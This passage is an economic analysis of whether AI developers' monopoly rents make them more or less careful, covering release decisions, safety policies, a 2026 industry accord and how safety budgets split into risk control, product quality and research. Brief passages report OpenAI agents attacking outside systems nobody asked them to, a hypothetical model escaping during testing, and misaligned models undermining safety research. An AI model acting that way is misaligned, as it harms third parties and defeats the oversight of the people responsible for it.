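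OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. In January, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, although two employees who reviewed such products had tried to stop the launch.

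This is the best example in AI supporting the franchise-value hypothesis. Dean's reason for caution was the one the theory predicts, and Google became bolder when a competitor threatened its most profitable business. The founders of Character.AI are also a useful comparison, because they released a chatbot with similar technology once they worked for a firm with little to lose. But they left Google because they wanted to release one, so their start-up would probably have been bolder than Google however much it had to lose.

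Google also had a commercial reason to wait. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement, so the replacement effect predicts the same delay even if Google did not care about safety. Executives may instead have underestimated demand.

Google's rents were still large when it sped up, and it was trying to defend them. A valuable franchise encourages caution only when caution protects the franchise. Suppose releasing a chatbot early brings a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost Google 10% of its search franchise, an average loss of 0.5%. While no rival has a chatbot, waiting costs nothing, so Google waits. If a rival's chatbot would take 2% of the franchise during a year's delay, Google releases its own. Both losses are shares of the same franchise, so a company with twice as much to lose would make the same choice.

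Meta shows another limit of the argument, because a firm with a great deal to lose may not expect to lose it through a particular product. Meta also had large advertising rents, yet it let anyone download and modify its Llama models for free. Korinek and Vipra explain that giving the models away did not undercut Meta's main source of revenue.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. A new clause allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

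Relaxing safeguards when rivals do is consistent with the hypothesis, but monopoly profits are not needed to explain OpenAI's clause. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before and still cost as much. A charity with no profits might reason the same way. Anthropic put a similar provision in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024, when its commercial position was quite different. The clause also describes only what OpenAI might do.

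More direct evidence of haste came that month, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and both explanations could be true.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It added that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved hard to interpret, that governments had done little, and that no company could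 meet the strictest requirements by itself. The new version instead committed it to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Time that without firm limits the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision.

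This episode is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears. Anthropic gave competition as one reason for the change, but its value was rising. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, shortly before it changed the policy. If total value made firms careful, the promise should have become easier to keep. The change fits better with the view that prospective rents encourage speed, since most of the new value depended on keeping up with rivals. The remaining condition for a delay also fits that view, because a leader loses less by waiting.

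That same month, Anthropic also refused to let the American government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company thus gave up one restraint because it might fall behind but kept another and lost a customer as a result, so a single scale from careful to reckless does not describe both decisions.

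### Calls for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

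Rivalry between these companies was intense, so a simple version of the hypothesis would have predicted the opposite. But in models where firms can watch and respond to each other, they can hold back together once the danger is great enough. Another explanation is political. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and some legislators wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't set.

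Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common limits on speed would need agreement among companies, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later Anthropic filed the prospectus that Mowshowitz read as a plan to pursue this. These positions are consistent if Anthropic wants every company to slow down but fears doing so alone. They also make the essay weak evidence of what Anthropic will do without an agreement.

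David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to the companies' advantage.

The charge is plausible because a common slowdown could raise the leaders' rents. If it doubled the six-month lead in the earlier example, the lead would be worth nearly twice as much. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage. But a slowdown that did not apply to Chinese developers would help them catch up, and Amodei accepted that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The leaders could also both believe in the danger and profit from the slowdown, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

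OpenAI did take some steps that were probably against its commercial interests. Altman said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and on September 28 it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Such decisions are better evidence than endorsements. But investors were growing nervous about AI companies, so delaying a listing may have been less of a sacrifice.

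The next day Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

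*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies were already doing some of what they signed, and none of the measures above limits the speed of development, the factor that matters most in several models of AI races. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. It therefore does little to protect the signatories from new rivals, which counts against reading it as a successful bid for protection. That could change if Congress makes such audits compulsory and small developers find them expensive. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, so the argument about who gains from legislation is likely to continue.

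### What developers stand to lose

Lawsuits have so far cost the largest developers only small shares of their value. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, less than 1% of its valuation at the time, to settle copyright claims that it had copied books from pirate libraries. Claims over injuries could turn out differently. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Even a $10 billion award would be little more than 1% of the June valuation, but a court order restricting the product could cost OpenAI's owners much more.

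The damage from a catastrophe, by contrast, could exceed everything a developer owns. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that such an incident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, to cover. Several insurers, including AIG, had already asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, the Financial Times reported in November 2025.

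A developer without insurance bears more of its own losses, which should make it more careful about accidents it could survive. But no insurer inspects it or charges it premiums based on its risk. It still can't lose more than the company is worth, which limits deterrence for accidents larger than that. The prospectus concentrates on the losses that shareholders would bear. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

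Shareholders may worry more about politics than about their own company's accidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq had its largest one-day fall in 19 months on November 5, 2026, because investors expected closer scrutiny of AI after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. Such a fall hits careful and careless developers alike. One company can do little to prevent it by being careful, but every company has a reason to stop its rivals from causing a scandal.

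An AI developer can list on the stock market without giving its new shareholders much say in how much risk it takes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. The company must also weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests. Ordinary investors could lose their money in a disaster but have little power to demand caution beforehand. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing, which it expects in 2027.

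The owners of one developer, Character.AI, did lose most of their franchise value. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism. In December, the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform.

The timing does not establish that unsafe products destroyed the company. Google had rehired the company's founders in 2024, in a deal reported at $2.7 billion that also bought out earlier investors. The company later stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and larger companies offered competing chatbots. Any of these could have contributed to the collapse. The 2024 deal also makes the bankruptcy a weaker warning to others, because the people who had made the early safety decisions were paid before the franchise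 collapsed.

### What could test the hypothesis

These few episodes cannot test the hypothesis. Competition, capabilities, political pressure and the number of serious incidents all grew over the same years, and nobody can observe what the companies would have done with fewer rivals. Public promises are also a poor measure of care, because changes in a company's policy may not match changes in how much it tests.

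A better test would track what developers do before each release, including how many days and how much computing power they use for testing, how many known faults they leave unfixed, and how often safety staff delay a launch. Testing time alone would mislead, because automation can shorten it without making tests worse. Most of this information is private, but the auditors and embedded evaluators that developers promised in September could record it the same way at every company.

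Researchers would then need something that reduced some developers' rents but not others', for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a rival gives away an excellent coding model. Developers that earn most of their money from programmers would lose more than those that rely on chatbot subscriptions. If the developers that lost more then tested their models less than the others did, that would be evidence for the hypothesis, similar to the evidence from banks near newly opened state borders. Researchers would also have to measure existing and prospective rents separately, perhaps using profits from current products for existing rents and the company's market value for prospective ones.

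Even this test would have little power, because there are so few developers. Suppose the free model hurts four of the eight at the OECD's frontier. If all four then cut their testing more than any of the other four, chance would produce that pattern one time in 70. If one unaffected developer instead made deeper cuts than two of the affected ones, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in 18, which is too often for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers would need to combine several such shocks, or compare different products within the same company.

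## Is AI safety spending risk control, product quality or research?

An AI developer's safety budget might pay for guarding the company's servers, fixing errors that annoy customers, or studying how models work. Economists have analysed such decisions separately, in their work on banks, product markets and research, and competition does not have the same effect in each. Even a complete record of the budget would therefore not show how competition should affect it.

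Three tests show which of these literatures applies:

- Risk control lowers the chance of a loss to the firm. The firm would pay for it even if customers and rivals never found out.
- Product quality is something customers notice and pay for, or would leave over.
- Research produces knowledge that others can use without repeating the work.

One activity can pass more than one test. Let d be the amount by which it lowers the chance of a disaster, L what the disaster would cost the firm, q the extra profit from customers, and k the value to the firm of what it learns. A profit-seeking firm goes ahead if the cost is less than

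d × L + q + k.

Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $4 million. It also brings in $5 million from customers and produces knowledge worth $3 million. The total benefit is $12 million, so the firm goes ahead. Then new rivals halve the firm's value, and the reduction in risk is worth only $2 million. If customers can now switch easily, the revenue from them might rise to $8 million, which would bring the total to $13 million. If customers don't respond and the new rivals copy the findings, the total could fall below $10 million. In either case, the firm's calculation leaves out benefits to the rest of the public.

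### Sorting the work

| Activity | Main class | Second class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Risk control | Product quality | It prevents scandals and lawsuits, but customers notice when a model refuses legitimate requests |
| Reliability work | Product quality | None | Customers see the errors and can change supplier |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Risk control | None | Theft would give away the developer's lead, and few customers can check the protection |
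| Dangerous-capability testing | Risk control | Research | It shows which safeguards a model needs, and other developers can reuse the methods |
| Interpretability (studying how models work internally) | Research | None | The findings can help anyone who builds similar models |
| Alignment research (making models act as intended) | Research | Product quality | Rivals can copy the methods, and customers want models that follow instructions |
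| Delaying a release | Risk control | Product quality | It gives time to find dangers, and also to fix ordinary faults |

Refusal training is hard to classify because more of it can make the product worse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would at first limit its Astra model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. It also reports that Anthropic released new versions of its models the same week, partly in response to complaints that the earlier ones refused too readily.

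Alignment research can also be risk control. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into future models. A developer that uses its own models to build the next ones would suffer directly if those models behaved badly, even if no customer used them.

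Developers publish little about how much they spend on each kind of work. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share does not measure total effort. The figure also doesn't separate risk control, product quality and research.

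### Can anyone separate safety work from capability work?

Some critics would reject this classification because the same work often makes a model both safer and more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined dozens of chat models' results on many tests into a single measure of general capability, then compared that measure with the models' scores on common safety tests. Scores on many of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

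This correlation is a good reason to distrust those tests as measures of safety spending, but it is weaker evidence that safety work can't be separated from capability work. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would make the two scores rise together even if different teams did the two kinds of work.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers measure how much each safety method also adds to general capabilities. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a capability test is associated with 0.8 extra points on a safety test. If a new method raises the safety score by 10 points and the capability score by 2, greater capability would account for 1.6 of the 10 points, and the method itself would account for the other 8.4. This estimate is only as good as the safety test, and a method that adds nothing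 to capability today may help increase it later.

The overlap also affects which safety work gets funded. A developer in a race has a commercial reason to fund safety work that makes its models more capable, though this may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Funding for safety work that adds nothing to capability depends on fear of loss, customer demand or motives other than profit. If competition reduces safety spending, this second kind of work is more likely to be cut, and the cut might not be visible in the total safety budget.

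### Risk control

The banking literature applies most directly to risk control, much of which is routine. Anthropic's monitoring system checks its AI agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. An Anthropic risk report covers the company's defences against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, including how it deals with universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions.

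If the franchise-value hypothesis is right, higher existing rents should increase this spending, and competition that reduces those rents should lower it. Evidence from American banks makes the direction of this effect fairly credible for established firms that would lose their profits through their own failures. Nobody has measured the effect for AI developers. The incentive also covers only what the firm itself could lose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that incentives are weaker still when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

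The prospect of future rents usually makes developers less careful, as in most race models, because testing and delaying releases slow them down. But it can lead them to spend more on securing model weights. If a lead is worth $6 billion and theft would end it, a measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $60 million to the developer. If stronger competition halves the value of the lead, the same measure is worth $30 million.

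A race also discourages security that slows researchers down. One drastic option is keeping the most valuable models on isolated networks. Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap in May 2026 that it doubted this was feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the first phase of its more experimental security projects by four and a half months to concentrate on broader improvements that it thought would do more for safety. That may have been the right choice, but it shows that even a developer with good reason to protect its models has to prioritize its security work.

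For some accidents, risk control is almost the only commercial motive for safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's users from those that hurt outsiders. An example of the second kind is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone has bought it. The victims, like those of pollution from cars, are not customers who could switch to a competitor.

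A delayed release is hard to classify from outside because a company can have several reasons for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a model that Anthropic used internally but had not released. The company might have thought it too dangerous, worried that it would help others advance, or built it only for specialised tasks. A company might also fear government action. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum's view that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model in case a government order cost it billions in revenue. That would also be risk control, but it would protect the public only if the government objected to dangerous models.

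### Product quality

Customers' ability to recognise safety matters more here than the developer's fear of failure. Tsoy's October 2026 paper has the most detailed model of this case, which covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophic risk.

For example, several competing travel agencies might use one developer's model for their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, its agency bears the fines or the damage to its reputation. The developer trains the model first and bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training.

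Let N be the amount of useful safety data behind an agency's chatbot, including the developer's contribution. The average cost of accidents per sale is b/N^β, so more data helps, but each extra unit helps less. If a unit of data costs the agency λ, it adds data until

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

unless the developer has already supplied that much. Here A is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win sales from its rivals. That is a gain to the agency but not to the industry, so A is larger for a single agency than for all of them together, by a factor of

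(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are.

For γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the table shows the amount of safety data behind each agency's chatbot as a percentage of what each of two competing agencies would choose.

| Competing agencies | What each agency chooses | Best for the industry's profit | Best for profit and customers together |
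|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

The agencies always choose more safety than would maximise their joint profit, because each tries to take customers from the others. With ten agencies, they choose slightly more than would maximise profits and customers' gains combined. That total excludes any harm from accidents for which customers receive no compensation. But each agency invests less in safety as rivals arrive, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost, so the result does not mean that adding competitors makes each product safer.

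The developer's training helps every agency, but the developer receives only part of the gain through its fees. Suppose it gets half the gain through a flat subscription, and its data is less useful than the agencies' own, so that 100 units of it count as only 10. It then collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up the difference and their chatbots end up equally safe, but each agency pays for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. If there are many agencies, the developer may invest so much that they stop training their chatbots, and safety then depends on the developer alone.

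In Tsoy's rough extension of the model to several developers, adding developers lowers fees but does not change safety. This would mean that the number of leading AI companies has no effect on everyday errors. The result is hard to rely on because the simplest version matches agencies with developers at random, so a developer cannot win customers by offering a safer model. Making the developer liable for accidents that the agencies already pay for only raises fees to cover the cost.

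Customers differ in how much safety they demand. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the American security think tank CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers, who often know less about the risks and don't bear all of them. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists reliability and security among the challenges to wider adoption of AI. Businesses that care about reliability give developers a strong reason to reduce errors, but much less reason to stop a model from helping a criminal attack somebody else.

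Higher existing rents have no clear effect on product quality. They give a developer more reason to protect its reputation, as in the condition for honest selling, but a developer whose customers cannot leave has little reason to improve. The hope of winning customers should increase spending on safety visible to them, and so should competition, provided it does not cut the profit on each sale too far. The English hospital reforms support this, though customers sometimes reward leniency, as they did with the New York garages. For AI, the prediction rests on theory and is more credible for reliability than for refusals.

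### Research

Research often has a large fixed cost, so whether it is worth funding depends on the developer's size. Suppose a $30 million project would prevent accidents that would cost developers $1 per customer. A monopolist with 100 million customers would save $100 million, so it would fund the project. If five developers split those customers equally, each would save only $20 million, so none would fund it. Trout expects competition to reduce safety research for this reason when the cost is fixed and comes before any sales.

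If the developer that made the discovery could keep it secret and win another $15 million of business from its rivals, it would gain $35 million and go ahead with the project. But then most of the industry's customers would get no benefit. If all five developers could copy the result immediately, the extra $15 million would disappear and the research wouldn't be done.

*Position* (2025) applies this argument to AI, citing Arrow's point that firms invest too little in ideas that others can copy. It proposes requiring leading developers to release small versions of their models, so that outside researchers can study them and find safety methods that also work on the large ones, and it argues that this would place little burden on developers. The benefit depends on how well findings from small models apply to large ones.

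The stronger view, that safety research is underfunded in every market structure, needs a second argument. A monopolist has no rivals to copy its research, but it can still spend too little because it doesn't bear the external losses, which fall on the public. If the same project cost $150 million and also prevented $900 million of harm to the public, the monopolist would refuse to pay for it, because it would receive only $100 million of the $1 billion total benefit. External losses therefore probably leave safety research underfunded whether there is one developer or many, and copying adds to the shortfall when there are rivals.

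A developer may even want a rival to copy its safety findings. If it fears that a catastrophe caused by the rival would ruin it too, it has a reason to share them that a maker of ordinary products would not have. The exception is findings that would also help the rival build more capable models.

Developers could share the cost through joint research. In the example, each of the five could pay $6 million and gain $20 million. Felstead argues that rival laboratories could combine complementary skills and still compete over their products. Another solution is to find someone who gains from safety across the whole industry. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, gives the example of car insurers, who jointly fund an institute that rates cars for crash safety and develops better technology. Insurers benefit when any car they cover becomes safer, whoever made it. Trout acknowledges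 that insurers rarely cooperate like this.

Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power for safety research from paying customers with taking it from research that makes AI more capable. In the main example, the developer takes it from customers, mostly early on, and they lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive before the most advanced AI arrives. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and no capability is delayed. A developer with a large existing business could therefore do much more safety research without falling behind. But in the paper a regulator decides how to divide the computing power, and a developer left to itself might use what it took from customers to race faster.

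Better safety research might also encourage racing, as compulsory safety work does in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When safety research becomes more productive in the paper's model, competing labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 66%.

Existing rents should therefore help research by providing money and, in a large firm, more customers who benefit from each discovery, but the firm may not want to spend the money this way. Prospective rents should draw people and computing power toward research that helps win the race, including safety research that does so, and away from other research. Stronger competition should reduce research that is expensive and easy to copy. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The closest evidence Trout cites is on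 pollution control, where one study found more investment in concentrated industries and later work contradicted it. The inverted U is no better a guide, because it describes patents, which exist to prevent copying.

Sharing some safety findings can hurt a developer even when it wants others to use them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning must contain proof, which may also reveal how advanced the laboratory's research is, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying developers to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Also letting developers warn a smaller audience confidentially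 can make that response much less likely.
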